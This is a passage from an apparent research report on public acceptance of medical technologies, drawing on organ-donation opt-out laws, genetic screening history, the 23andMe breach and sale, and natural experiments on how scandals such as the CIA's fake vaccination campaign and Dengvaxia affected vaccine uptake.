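Several governments have tried to close the gap between support and registration by changing the default. Under an opt-out law, also called presumed consent, every eligible adult is a potential donor unless they have refused. Early comparisons found registration rates about six times as high in opt-out countries as elsewhere, but this is weak evidence of acceptance because a person on such a register may never have thought about donation. Donor numbers are a better test. *Estimated Association Between Organ Availability and Presumed Consent in Solid Organ Transplant*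 cites a large review that linked opt-out laws to 20 to 25 percent more donors.

The newest evidence is less favorable to opt-out laws. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in donor rates in Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland, which all switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023, with changes in 18 countries that kept opt-in laws. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people a year, or about 7 percent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213). Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent (p = 0.026). In survey experiments for the same paper, people under an opt-out rule were more likely to think that the supply of organs was already sufficient, which would make giving a kidney to a stranger seem less necessary.

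Results varied widely around the average. Deceased donation rose by about 5 per million people in Wales and Argentina and fell by about 3 in England. Three of the six switches came in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic disrupted transplant programs. The comparison countries had the pandemic too, but it may have affected them differently, so the fall in living donors needs confirmation.

*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period in England and the Netherlands. In England, the share of families who agreed to donation when asked fell from 69 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2025, and the number of deceased donors was still below its 2019 level. Confidence in the National Health Service fell over the same years, and a government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the opt-out law was unlikely to have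 caused the decline in consent.

After the Dutch government asked every adult to register a choice about organ donation, consent across all potential donors stayed at about 35 percent. The share of potential donors registered as refusing rose from 16 to 39 percent, and staff no longer approached many of their families. The families they did approach were therefore a more willing group, and the consent rate among them rose from 48 to 56 percent.

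In both countries, more than half of families declined donation when the dead person had registered no choice and the law presumed consent. English law no longer makes relatives the decision-makers (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024, *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*), but doctors still need their cooperation and rarely proceed against their wishes. Presumed consent may give a grieving family little reason to think their relative wanted to donate. In HRSA's survey, 85 percent of Americans said they would donate a family member's organs if they knew that was the person's wish, and 69 percent said they would if they did not know the person's wishes.

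An opt-out law can also prompt refusals. In an HRSA survey, just over half of Americans said they would support one, but 37 percent said they would opt out. Spain, often cited as proof that such laws work, had 46.7 deceased donors per million people in 2022, more than twice England's rate in 2025 under a similar law. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* lists intensive care capacity, the organization of transplant services and public awareness among the likely reasons for such differences, though researchers do not know how much each contributes.

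## The historical record: genetic testing

A genetic test provides information about a person's genes, not treatment. Its benefit or harm depends on who learns the result and what they do with it. This makes it the closest of the five technologies to an information system. Giving blood or saliva is almost harmless, so people who refuse a test usually do so because they don't want to know the result or don't want someone else to know it.

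### Sickle cell screening in the United States

Sickle cell anemia is an inherited blood disease that in the United States mainly affects Black people. A child develops it only if both parents pass on the sickle variant. People with one copy of the variant, known as carriers, are usually healthy. About one Black American in 10 or 12 is a carrier, and about one in 400 to 600 has the disease.

Black advocacy groups pressed for action against sickle cell disease in the late 1960s, according to *Newborn Screening for SCD in the USA and Canada*. Between 1970 and 1972, twelve states and the District of Columbia made screening compulsory. The medical historian Howard Markel, in *Scientific Advances and Social Risks*, doubts that these laws had a clear purpose. Most of the people screened were schoolchildren or young adults, and those who had the disease probably already knew. Doctors could not prevent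 the damage it caused, or test a fetus safely and inexpensively. Carriers could use the result only to decide whom to marry or whether to have children.

Legislators also wrote the sickle cell laws carelessly. New York required a test before marriage for anyone "not of the Caucasian, Indian, or Oriental races". The District of Columbia classed sickle cell as a communicable disease. Some programs used a blood test that could not distinguish carriers from patients. In a 1974 survey of 160 physicians, one in seven thought that carriers were ill. The laws generally did not provide for counseling or require that results be kept confidential.

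This confusion harmed healthy carriers. Some insurers refused them life or health coverage, some employers would not hire them, and the Air Force Academy turned them away. The armed forces had some grounds for concern, much more than insurers and most civilian employers had. *Genomic medicine in the military* describes the deaths of four Navy recruits, all carriers, during training at moderate altitude. In 1970 a military safety committee restricted carriers' work in aviation, diving and special forces. The evidence of danger became increasingly contradictory, and in 1981 the Defense Department ordered the services to drop the restrictions.

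Some Black leaders called for a boycott of the screening programs. In 1972 Ted Veal of the People's Health Council of New York described compulsory screening as "genocidal health practices". Black organizations had originally asked for screening, so a general dislike of genetics is unlikely to explain this reaction.

Congress passed the National Sickle Cell Anemia Control Act later that year. It funded education, counseling and research as well as testing, and made participation in federally funded programs voluntary. Screening gained a clear medical purpose in 1986, when a randomized trial found that two daily doses of penicillin saved the lives of young children with the disease. *Advances and Gaps in Global Newborn Screening for Sickle Cell Disease* reports that in 1987 a National Institutes of Health conference recommended testing all newborns.

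Many Black parents valued the newborn test, according to Markel, but some clinicians still met people who feared any sickle cell testing, especially if their relatives had gone through the programs of the 1970s. In Rochester, New York, fewer than half of the pregnant Black women at risk of having an affected child used prenatal diagnosis in the 1980s. That figure is a poor measure of distrust, because a woman who would not consider an abortion had little reason to take the test.

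### Carrier programs with community support

Screening for Tay-Sachs disease began at about the same time and went much better. Tay-Sachs, which was most common among Ashkenazi Jews, destroys the nervous system and kills children by about age five. Doctors planned some of the first programs with rabbis and held them in synagogues, where volunteers answered questions. Staff asked for consent and kept results confidential. Markel reports that cases fell by 90 percent in the Jewish population of the United States and Canada.

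One program, Dor Yeshorim, went further and withheld the results from the people it tested. It served ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York, many of whom opposed abortion and married through matchmakers. Each young person received a code number. Before a match, the laboratory checked both numbers and gave a warning only if both people were carriers. Most carriers never learned their status, so nobody could hold it against them.

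Tay-Sachs screening had advantages besides community involvement. Doctors could already diagnose the disease before birth, it was always fatal, and Jewish Americans in the 1970s faced much less discrimination than Black Americans did.

The best-known national programs targeted beta-thalassemia, an inherited anemia whose severe form requires lifelong blood transfusions. About 12 percent of Cypriots carry it. Since the 1970s Cyprus has combined public education, compulsory screening before marriage, counseling and prenatal diagnosis, and births of affected children fell within a decade, according to *Mapping Current and Emerging Laboratory Techniques for Haemoglobinopathy Carrier Detection and Prevention*. *From Prenatal to Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis of β-Thalassemia* reports 120 affected newborns in Sardinia in 1977 and only three to five a year four decades later. Fewer births overall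 could explain only part of that drop, because the rate also fell, from one in 250 births before screening to one in 4,000 afterwards, according to Rosu (2012) in *One step forward in health promotion*.

Cyprus also made screening compulsory, so compulsion alone cannot explain the American backlash. The Cypriot rule applied to every couple rather than singling out a minority that already faced discrimination. Carriers could still marry each other, and prenatal diagnosis gave them a way to act on the result.

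Sardinian couples used prenatal diagnosis even when it was risky. Doctors there performed 8,564 invasive prenatal tests for thalassemia between 1977 and 2017. The most common method in the early years was possible only after about 18 weeks of pregnancy, and 5.2 percent of the women lost the fetus. The method that replaced it could be used much earlier, and 0.6 percent lost the fetus. Children with thalassemia are still born in Sardinia because some parents decline testing or reject abortion, and because the presumed father is sometimes not the biological one.

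A screening program can also exist without reaching people. *A National Registry of Thalassemia in Turkey* looked at 242 couples who had married since 2003 and had a child with thalassemia. Of these, 142 had married in provinces with a screening program but were never screened. Among the 100 who were screened, 25 never received their results, 15 received wrong information, 49 knew the risk but did not have a prenatal diagnosis, and 11 knowingly had an affected child. Because every couple in the study had an affected child, the figures don't measure uptake among Turkish couples in general, but they suggest that poor administration was a bigger problem than refusal.

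The main ethical criticism of these programs is that they count a birth that did not happen as a success. Rebecca Cokley, a disability rights advocate who supports abortion rights, told Retro Report how hard it was to talk about people aborting "kids like me". *Societal implications of expanded universal carrier screening* lists further objections to offering carrier tests to everyone. If fewer children are born with a disease, companies may have less reason to develop treatments, and society may become less willing to support families affected by it.

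These are mostly predictions, and experience with thalassemia suggests the opposite. The *Global Globin Network Consensus Paper* reports that countries with successful prevention programs spent the savings on existing patients, whose average age is now in the forties or fifties. As treatment improved, some parents chose to have affected children, so affected births in these countries settled at a low, steady rate. The network promotes prevention, so it is not a neutral source.

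Governments justified screening partly by the money it would save on lifelong transfusions, so a couple might reasonably wonder whether a counselor working for such a program is neutral about their decision. High uptake is weak evidence that people chose freely if they feel the state expects a particular answer.

### Huntington's disease and the gap between intention and use

Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement, thought and emotion, usually from middle age, and has no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. In most surveys done before a predictive test existed, more than half of the people at risk said they would take one. A test became available in the late 1980s, and a more accurate one in 1993. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the people at risk have been tested.

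Many people who said they intended to take the Huntington's test did not, but *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, which reviews this evidence while planning a survey on a bone disease, notes that nobody who lacked that intention went on to take it.

*Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists the usual reasons for declining a test: worry about the effect on one's children, fear of a bad result, and a decision not to know. People who go ahead mostly want to end the uncertainty or plan their lives. I suspect people could easily imagine the relief of good news when the test was hypothetical, but had to think about bad news once they faced a real appointment. They could not unlearn a bad result, and doctors had no treatment to delay the disease.

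The effort of getting tested may also explain some of the gap. In Genoa, applicants went through counseling with a geneticist, a psychologist and a neurologist. Mandich, Lamp and colleagues (*1993–2014*, 2017) counted 299 applicants there over about two decades, or roughly 14 a year. Some people who have not taken the test may only be putting it off.

Stated intentions can therefore greatly overpredict use, and opinion polls about medical AI have the same weakness. Organ donation has a similar gap between support and registration, but more often because of inattention than dread. In genetic testing, the gap is probably smaller when a result leads to useful treatment. The Paget's disease protocol cites evidence that an effective preventive treatment makes genetic testing more acceptable, and sickle cell screening became easier to defend once penicillin could protect the babies it identified.

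### The 2008 law against genetic discrimination

Some people avoid genetic tests because they fear what others will do with the results, and employers have given them reason to worry. *Voluntary workplace genomic testing* describes companies that screened workers for genes, including the sickle cell variant, that might make certain jobs more dangerous for them. The screening could protect workers, but it could also help a company avoid liability for making them ill.

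The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) addressed employment and health insurance, where sickle cell carriers had suffered most. According to *Multisystem Proteinopathy Due to VCP Mutations*, the act bars employers from asking for genetic information or using it in employment decisions, and bars health insurers from using it to deny coverage or set premiums.

The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, employers with fewer than 15 workers, or the military. These omissions are serious for someone at risk of Huntington's or Alzheimer's disease, who may need years of nursing care. *Desire for predictive testing for Alzheimer's disease* names losing eligibility for long-term care insurance as a possible harm of testing.

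There is little evidence that GINA reduced fear or increased testing. Genetic tests became far cheaper after it passed, so a rise in their use would not show that the law had worked. *Massively Parallel Sequencing for Rare Genetic Disorders* reports that fear of insurers still deters people from tests their doctors have good reason to recommend, and that few people know about the laws protecting them.

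Canada's experience is also discouraging. In 2017 the country made it a crime to require a genetic test, or the disclosure of a result, as a condition of a contract or service. *Risk-Stratified Approach to Breast Cancer Screening in Canada* later found that about a third of the women surveyed were very concerned about employers or insurers using their information, and another third had some concern. The paper reported little change from earlier attitudes, but it compared separate surveys, which is weaker evidence than following the same people before and after the law. It also noted that the law had passed with very limited public discussion, so some of the women may not have known about the protection.

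The fear of insurance discrimination may be larger than the risk. *Genetics and Personal Insurance* says that documented cases are mostly limited to a few well-known inherited conditions. But those records cannot include people who avoid testing, and GINA does not prohibit the life insurance discrimination that some Americans fear.

### 23andMe and the FDA

The California company 23andMe, founded in 2006, sold genetic tests directly to the public. Customers mailed in saliva and received reports on their ancestry and disease risk, with no doctor involved.

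In November 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop selling its health reports because the company had not shown that they were accurate. The agency warned, for example, that a false result for a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery. The company stopped issuing new health reports but kept selling ancestry tests. The FDA then authorized the health reports in stages: a carrier test for a rare disorder in 2015, risk reports for ten conditions including Parkinson's and Alzheimer's in 2017, and a test for three breast cancer variants in 2018. Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder and longtime chief executive, told Congress in the House Oversight Committee's *Securing Americans' Genetic Information* (2025) that, as part of this process, the company had retested samples from customers with rare variants, using a second method, to prove that its results were right.

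The warning did no lasting harm to demand. 23andMe eventually had more than 15 million customers, though many were mainly curious about their ancestors and may never have heard of the dispute. More than 80 percent of customers agreed to let researchers use their data.

### The breach and the bankruptcy

The FDA had examined the accuracy of 23andMe's results, but the company's worst failure was a breach of customers' privacy. In 2023 attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into some customers' accounts. Many customers had chosen to share information with genetic relatives, so the attackers could collect data on about 6.9 million people. They reportedly targeted customers of Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry.

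23andMe at first blamed the breach on customers who had reused passwords. It had offered a second login check but had not required it, and Wojcicki defended this as the industry standard at the time. California later accused the company of ignoring warnings and playing down the breach.

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026), the company attributed the filing to the breach and the lawsuits over it, more competition, and falling demand for genetic tests. Smalley (2026), in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*, says that the market had been shrinking and the breach "dealt the final blow". Customers also needed to buy the test only once, so the company had to keep finding new customers or other ways to earn money from the data. The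 bankruptcy therefore does not clearly show that the breach turned the public against genetic testing.

Its customers' genetic data was the most valuable thing 23andMe had left to sell. The main federal health privacy law covers doctors and insurers but generally not companies like 23andMe. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman noted that the company's privacy statement did not explicitly mention a transfer of data in bankruptcy until June 2022, and that many customers seldom logged in and might not have known about the change (report discussed in Loeb & Loeb, 2025).

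The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid. OPB (2025) reports that more than two dozen states sued to stop the sale, arguing that genetic data was not ordinary property. After the bidding reopened, TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that Wojcicki had set up that May, won with $305 million. At the congressional hearing, members of both parties asked that customers' approval be required before their data was transferred. The Record's *23andMe leadership grilled by lawmakers demanding answers about data security* reports that neither Wojcicki nor interim chief executive Joe Selsavage would commit to this. A judge approved the sale on June 27, 2025.

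Customers could still delete their data. Selsavage testified on June 10 that about 1.9 million people had asked to do so since the bankruptcy filing. He put this at roughly 15 percent of customers, though 1.9 million out of 15 million is closer to 13 percent. Either figure is high, given that people had to log in and find the right setting. The remaining customers had not necessarily accepted the sale, since some must have missed the news or forgotten they had an account, and one congressman complained that the deletion option was hard to find.

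Deletion had limits too. The company kept the customer's name, email address and purchase records, and it could not remove data from research that was already finished. Customers also could not delete what a relative's test revealed about them.

TTAM agreed to keep customers' rights to delete their data and withdraw from research, according to the Utah Attorney General's Office. The lawsuits over the breach mostly ended in 2026. In July a judge approved $46.75 million for the victims, including $14.29 million already paid out. The total is less than $7 for each person affected. That month the company also settled with 42 attorneys general for $18 million. *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that TTAM must carry out risk analyses and set up an advisory board on data security. Britain and Spain had imposed fines of £2.3 million and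 €2.4 million.

California did not agree to a settlement until October, and the $6 million deal still needed the bankruptcy court's approval. *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) emphasizes that customers keep the right to have their data deleted.

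## Natural experiments: what visible failures did to uptake

The historical cases seldom show how much a failure changed uptake. Vaccination recovered after the Cutter incident, for example, but nobody knows how many more parents would have vaccinated their children if it had never happened. For some later failures, economists have used natural experiments to estimate the effect.

### How difference-in-differences works

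Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a heavily exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company falsified its vaccine safety records. In North district, where most people read the paper, the share of babies vaccinated falls from 80 percent to 70 percent. In South district, where few people read it, the share falls from 75 percent to 72 percent. Some of North's 10-point fall would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because clinics everywhere cut their hours. South's 3-point fall is an estimate of that part, and the rest is the estimated effect of the news:

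*effect = (70 − 80) − (72 − 75) = −7 percentage points*

Without the news, North would have vaccinated about 77 percent of its babies, so a loss of 7 points is a fall of about 9 percent.

The two districts can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the news. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they usually check whether the districts changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable. The method also misses any effect the districts share. If the report frightened some parents in South too, the true effect in North was larger than 7 points.

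### The fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign there as cover for collecting DNA from the children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know its real purpose. *The Guardian* exposed the scheme that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long claimed that vaccines were a plot to sterilize Muslims, now had a real case of a vaccinator working for foreign spies, and they cited Afridi in a religious ruling against polio workers.

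Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the exposure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties in the 2008 election. They expected parents in the more Islamist districts to hear more of the Taliban's propaganda and find it more believable. Their sample included about 18,800 children under two, and they counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it recorded on a card.

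For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support (the typical spread between districts), the share of children with a first polio dose fell by an extra 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The extra drop was 5.4 points for both the measles and DTP vaccines. These are relative falls of 12 to 20 percent, but a Cato Institute brief by the same economists gives 9 to 13 percent, so the size is less certain than the direction. Vaccination rates hardly changed in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support.

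First doses of the polio and DTP vaccines fell about 3 points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumor that the vaccines were meant to sterilize girls in particular. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to consult formal health workers about a sick child and more likely to use traditional birth attendants. In slides for a 2020 conference, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann reported that trust in public-sector workers had also fallen.

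A shortage of vaccinators is an unlikely explanation. The Taliban's campaign of killing health workers began only in July 2012, when the youngest children in the main sample were born, and the number of vaccination drives had not fallen more in Islamist districts than elsewhere.

The study's main weakness is that it cannot fully separate the CIA's deception from the Taliban's use of it. Vaccination fell most where people did not follow or trust the mainstream media, even though those media had covered the scheme widely. The Taliban's propaganda therefore probably mattered more than the news, although the data on media habits come from a survey taken two years after the scheme was exposed. A similar deception might do much less damage in a country where no organized group wanted to exploit it.

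### The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism

A visible failure can also be imaginary. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper suggesting that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) caused autism. Most of his co-authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, but the claim became far more prominent on American television in 2007, when celebrities such as the actress Jenny McCarthy were promoting it and a federal vaccine court was hearing cases brought by parents of autistic children. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

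For *The Impact of Vaccine Misinformation*, Tangvatcharapong (2024) had two assistants read transcripts from six networks and count the stories that reported the claim without saying it was false. The number rose from an average of 7.5 a year between 2001 and 2006 to 33 in 2007 and about 80 in 2008.

Almost every household had a television, so no group of parents was unexposed. The study instead compared the parents most likely to worry with those least likely to. Autism is more common among boys and the children of older parents, and first-time parents are less likely to have already made up their minds about vaccines. The first group was therefore the parents of firstborn boys with mothers over 30, and the second was the parents of later-born girls with mothers under 30.

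After the surge in coverage, MMR vaccination in the first group fell by 3.3 percentage points at 15 months of age and 4.1 points at 29 months, relative to the second. Only about 8 percent of all 29-month-olds were unvaccinated, so a 4-point difference is substantial. From 2013 on, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

These estimates are good but not conclusive evidence. They are probably too low, because the coverage must have influenced some parents in the comparison group. But the two groups also differed in income and education. When the analysis allowed each group to follow its own long-term trend, the estimates for the years up to 2012 stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

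### Forced injections in colonial Africa

The failure with the longest-lasting effect was the French colonial campaign against sleeping sickness in central Africa, which most people alive today never experienced. Between 1921 and 1956, colonial governments sent medical teams from village to village to fight the disease, which is deadly and spread by the tsetse fly. The teams examined people by force and injected them with drugs that often did not work and could cause blindness, gangrene or death.

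In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) used French military archives to work out how often the teams had visited each part of five present-day countries, then compared these records with recent health surveys. The average area had received visits in 15 years. That level of exposure was associated with a vaccination rate 5.8 percentage points lower among young children today, in a region where the average child had received about half of nine recommended vaccines. It was also associated with a 5.4 percentage point higher rate of refusing a free blood test for anemia or HIV, which only about 5 percent of people refused overall.

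Nobody measured trust in medicine before the campaigns, so this is not a difference-in-differences study. The French might have sent more teams to places that already distrusted outsiders. To deal with this, Lowes and Montero used soil to predict where the teams went. Growing cassava exposes people to tsetse flies, partly because they have to soak the roots in water, and officials knew that cassava areas had more sleeping sickness. Places with soil better suited to cassava than to millet, an older crop, therefore received more visits for a reason unrelated to villagers' attitudes. Using only the differences in visits predicted by soil, Lowes and Montero estimated larger effects, with vaccination 12.5 points lower and refusals 8.2 points higher.

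The estimate would be wrong if cassava soil affected vaccination other than through the campaigns. Cameroon offers a test, because Britain governed part of it and did not run these campaigns. Near the old colonial border, soil predicted vaccination and blood test refusals on the formerly French side but not on the formerly British side. This makes the causal explanation fairly convincing, although much else happened in the 60 years between the injections and the surveys.

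### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In April 2016, the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease dengue. In November 2017, its manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine protected people who had already had dengue but could make a later infection more severe in those who had not. By then, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

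The vaccine probably still did much more good than harm. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, estimated that over five years it would prevent about ten severe cases for each one it caused. They assumed that 85 percent of the children had already had dengue and that the risks would match those in the clinical trials. For a child who had never had dengue, however, the risks of the vaccine outweighed its benefits, and her parents had no way of knowing this when they agreed to it.

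The announcement soon became a political fight. A new government had taken office in 2016, and some officials said children had died because its corrupt predecessor had adopted the vaccine. Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, describe a televised autopsy by the Public Attorney's office and a viral post that called the program genocide. The 19 policymakers they interviewed recalled that legal investigations often prevented health department doctors from speaking publicly. The government suspended the vaccine in December 2017 and banned it in February 2019.

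The share of surveyed Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018, according to *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy* (London Centre for Neglected Tropical Disease Research, 2018). The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82 to 21 percent. The questions were about vaccines in general, so the loss of confidence extended well beyond Dengvaxia.

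This before-and-after survey is weaker evidence than the Pakistani study because it has no comparison group. The 61-point drop includes the effects of anything else that changed Filipinos' views between 2015 and 2018, including the change of government. The measure also exaggerates rejection, since a parent who went from agreeing strongly to agreeing somewhat counts as a loss but may still vaccinate her children. Even so, it is hard to think of another event that could explain most of such a large fall. In Indonesia, where Muslim leaders had publicly questioned the MMR vaccine, the share calling vaccines important fell by only about 15 points between 2015 and 2019.

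That figure comes from de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues (2020), who combined 290 surveys from 149 countries in *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*. They estimated that the corresponding fall in the Philippines by the end of 2019 was 23 points, with a wide margin of error. This is much smaller than 61 points, partly because belief in the importance of vaccines had begun to recover in 2018, though belief in their safety and effectiveness recovered less. Wachinger, Reñosa and colleagues (2025), in *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, say that confidence seemed to be rebounding by 2020, when the pandemic brought new problems.

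Use of routine childhood vaccines also seems to have fallen, and the Philippines had outbreaks of measles and polio in 2019. Understaffed clinics and the difficulty of reaching remote islands had already been holding vaccination back, so the Dengvaxia affair was not the only cause. A speaker quoted in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* said that the affair later reduced COVID-19 vaccination in the Philippines and several neighboring countries. That is plausible, but the effect would be hard to separate from doubts about the COVID-19 vaccines themselves.

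### Organ donors in the United States and Germany

Organ donation had a similar shock in 2024. A congressional subcommittee heard that in 2021, staff at a Kentucky hospital had been preparing to remove Anthony Thomas Hoover's organs when he began to move and cry. Doctors stopped the procedure and he survived. HRSA, which oversees the transplant system, then reviewed 351 cases in which donation had been authorized but never completed. All were handled by the organ recovery organization involved in Hoover's case, which is now part of Network for Hope. In July 2025 the government reported that 103 of the cases had worrying features, and that at least 28 patients may not have been dead when the process of recovering their organs began.

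In the week after the Hoover story became national news, an average of 170 people a day removed themselves from the national donor registry, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023. Removals rose again in the summer of 2025. But about 170 million Americans are registered, so even 100,000 removals would be only about 0.06 percent of registrants. Only about three deaths in 1,000 happen in a way that allows organ donation, so that many removals would mean roughly 300 fewer potential donors, spread over several decades.

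Removals are therefore a good sign of alarm but a poor measure of lost organs. The removal figures also leave out Kentuckians who now say no when a clerk asks them to register, and families who refuse donation at the bedside.

The number of deceased kidney donors in the United States fell in 2025, and removals from donor registries can explain almost none of the drop. More refusals by families could explain some of it, as could greater caution among hospitals and recovery organizations, which had good reason to stop whenever a patient showed any sign of life. Deaths from drug overdoses, which had become an important source of donors, had also fallen sharply. Comparing Kentucky with states where the story got less attention would be more informative than the national total. In 2026 the federal government moved to decertify Network for Hope, a step that may reassure some people and alarm others.

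In 2012 investigators found that doctors at several German transplant centers, including Göttingen and Leipzig, had falsified medical data to make their patients look sicker and move them up the waiting list for livers. The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 1,046 in 2012 and 876 in 2013. It reached a low of 797 in 2017 and was still below 1,000 in 2024.

The numbers had started to fall in 2011, before the scandal, although the decline is usually attributed to a loss of public trust. German researchers later found from hospital records that the number of potential donors rose between 2010 and 2015, while hospitals reported fewer of them to the organization that coordinates donation. Much of the decline therefore came from cases where no one got as far as asking the family for consent. The scandal may have made hospital staff less willing to take part, but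 they also lacked time and money for the work.

### Does deception do more damage than error?

Laboratory evidence suggests that hiding a failure makes the loss of trust worse. In the experiments by Eiser and White described earlier, trust collapsed only when managers both missed a danger and hid it. The field evidence is less clear. The CIA's deception seriously harmed vaccination in parts of Pakistan, but opinion in the Philippines also fell steeply after an error that the manufacturer itself had announced.

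Japan's experience with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, was more extreme. In June 2013, after reports of side effects, the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite figures showing that about 70 percent of girls born between 1994 and 1998 had received it, compared with 0.6 percent of those born in 2000. Nobody had deceived these families, and scientists had not shown that the vaccine caused the reported illnesses. The ministry acted so soon after the reports that the effects of the two are hard to separate, but the near-total collapse in uptake suggests that the loss of the official recommendation caused much of the decline.

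How officials behaved also helps explain why Dengvaxia, whose harm was mostly a statistical risk, did more lasting damage than the Cutter incident. After Cutter, American officials broadly agreed in public, while Philippine officials accused one another of killing children over Dengvaxia. Other countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by changing the vaccine's label and guidelines.

Whether a failure counts as an error or a deception also depends on what people believe. Many Filipinos saw Dengvaxia as a deception because they came to think that corrupt officials had knowingly endangered their children. People in Japan came to see the Wada case the same way once they suspected that Wada had taken the heart of a living patient. An honest error can do as much damage as a lie if nobody the public trusts can show that it was honest.

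### How far the harm spread, and how long it lasted

In some cases the damage was limited to one product. Tangvatcharapong found no convincing effect of the autism claim on other American vaccines. Chickenpox vaccination appeared to fall by 4.4 points, but the gap between the two groups had been changing before 2007, so the drop can't be reliably attributed to the claim. But a similar study in Italy found that uptake of every type of childhood vaccine fell after a court in 2012 accepted the claimed link between MMR and autism. The court's endorsement may have made the claim seem relevant to vaccination in general.

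The harm seems to spread furthest when people blame whoever delivers the technology. In Pakistan the same health workers gave every vaccine, so a parent who suspected them of spying had reason to refuse all vaccines. Central Africans' distrust covers medicine as a whole but apparently goes no further. Lowes and Montero found that people in heavily visited areas of Cameroon and Gabon trusted their neighbors, the police and local government as much as people elsewhere did. The World Bank's health projects also did worse in those areas, but its other projects did not.

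Recovery took anywhere from about a year to more than half a century. In Pakistan, the effect was already weaker among children born after mid-2012, around the time vaccinators began carrying religious rulings in favor of vaccines and working with local religious leaders. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this may have helped, but they could not test it. The American autism scare faded within about five years, after the vaccine court ruled against the claim and the journal retracted Wakefield's paper.

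In central Africa, the distrust seems to pass from parents to children. A person's willingness to take a blood test depends on how heavily the campaigns affected her own ethnic group, even if she now lives somewhere else. The attitudes of her current neighbors' ethnic groups also seem to matter. The French forced treatment on millions of people over several decades, whereas the CIA's campaign in Abbottabad lasted a few months and most Pakistanis only heard about it. That difference may explain why the effect faded so much faster in Pakistan, but two cases are too few to be sure.

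## Trials and surveys on endorsement, approval and compensation in medicine

A randomized trial can isolate one influence on acceptance, which events like Japan's HPV vaccine scare seldom do. Researchers have run good trials of professional endorsement. They have studied approval mostly through hypothetical vaccines and the events of 2021, and the evidence on compensation is limited.

### Telling people what doctors think

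*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that the Czech medical chamber ran of its members for the study in February 2021, before most Czechs could get a COVID-19 vaccine. Of the 9,650 doctors who replied, 89 percent trusted the approved vaccines. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, but 88 percent of Czech doctors later chose vaccination, so the survey result was probably close to the true share among all Czech doctors.

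In a sample of 2,101 adults, almost nine in ten underestimated the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was half. Most of those who guessed too low thought doctors were divided over the vaccines rather than hostile to them. The researchers suspect that news reports created this impression by giving equal time to both sides.

In March the researchers randomly chose half of the sample to see three charts of the doctors' answers, then asked everyone about vaccination 11 more times, until the end of November. After two weeks, the share who intended to get vaccinated was about 3 percentage points higher in the group that saw the charts. By July, when every adult could have the vaccine, the share who had received at least one dose was about 4 points higher in that group (3.5 or 4.4, depending on how the analysis adjusts for chance differences between the groups).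 The gap lasted until the study ended. Between 70 and 75 percent of the group that didn't see the charts were vaccinated, so the charts persuaded roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.

People reported their own vaccinations, but few seem to have lied. Only two gave a different answer to a second survey company, and the informed group was just as able to produce official certificates. The charts raised people's average estimate of doctors' trust by only 5 points, which seems too little to explain the rise in vaccination. Perhaps a few people changed their minds completely while most soon forgot the figure.

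A similar message had no clear effect on attitudes in Poland. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception*, surveyed 699 Poles and found that those who thought scientists agreed about the vaccines had much more favorable attitudes. In two experiments, telling people that scientists agreed raised their estimates of the agreement but did not measurably change their attitudes or intentions. The survey correlation may therefore have arisen because people who trust scientists both like vaccines and assume that scientists agree.

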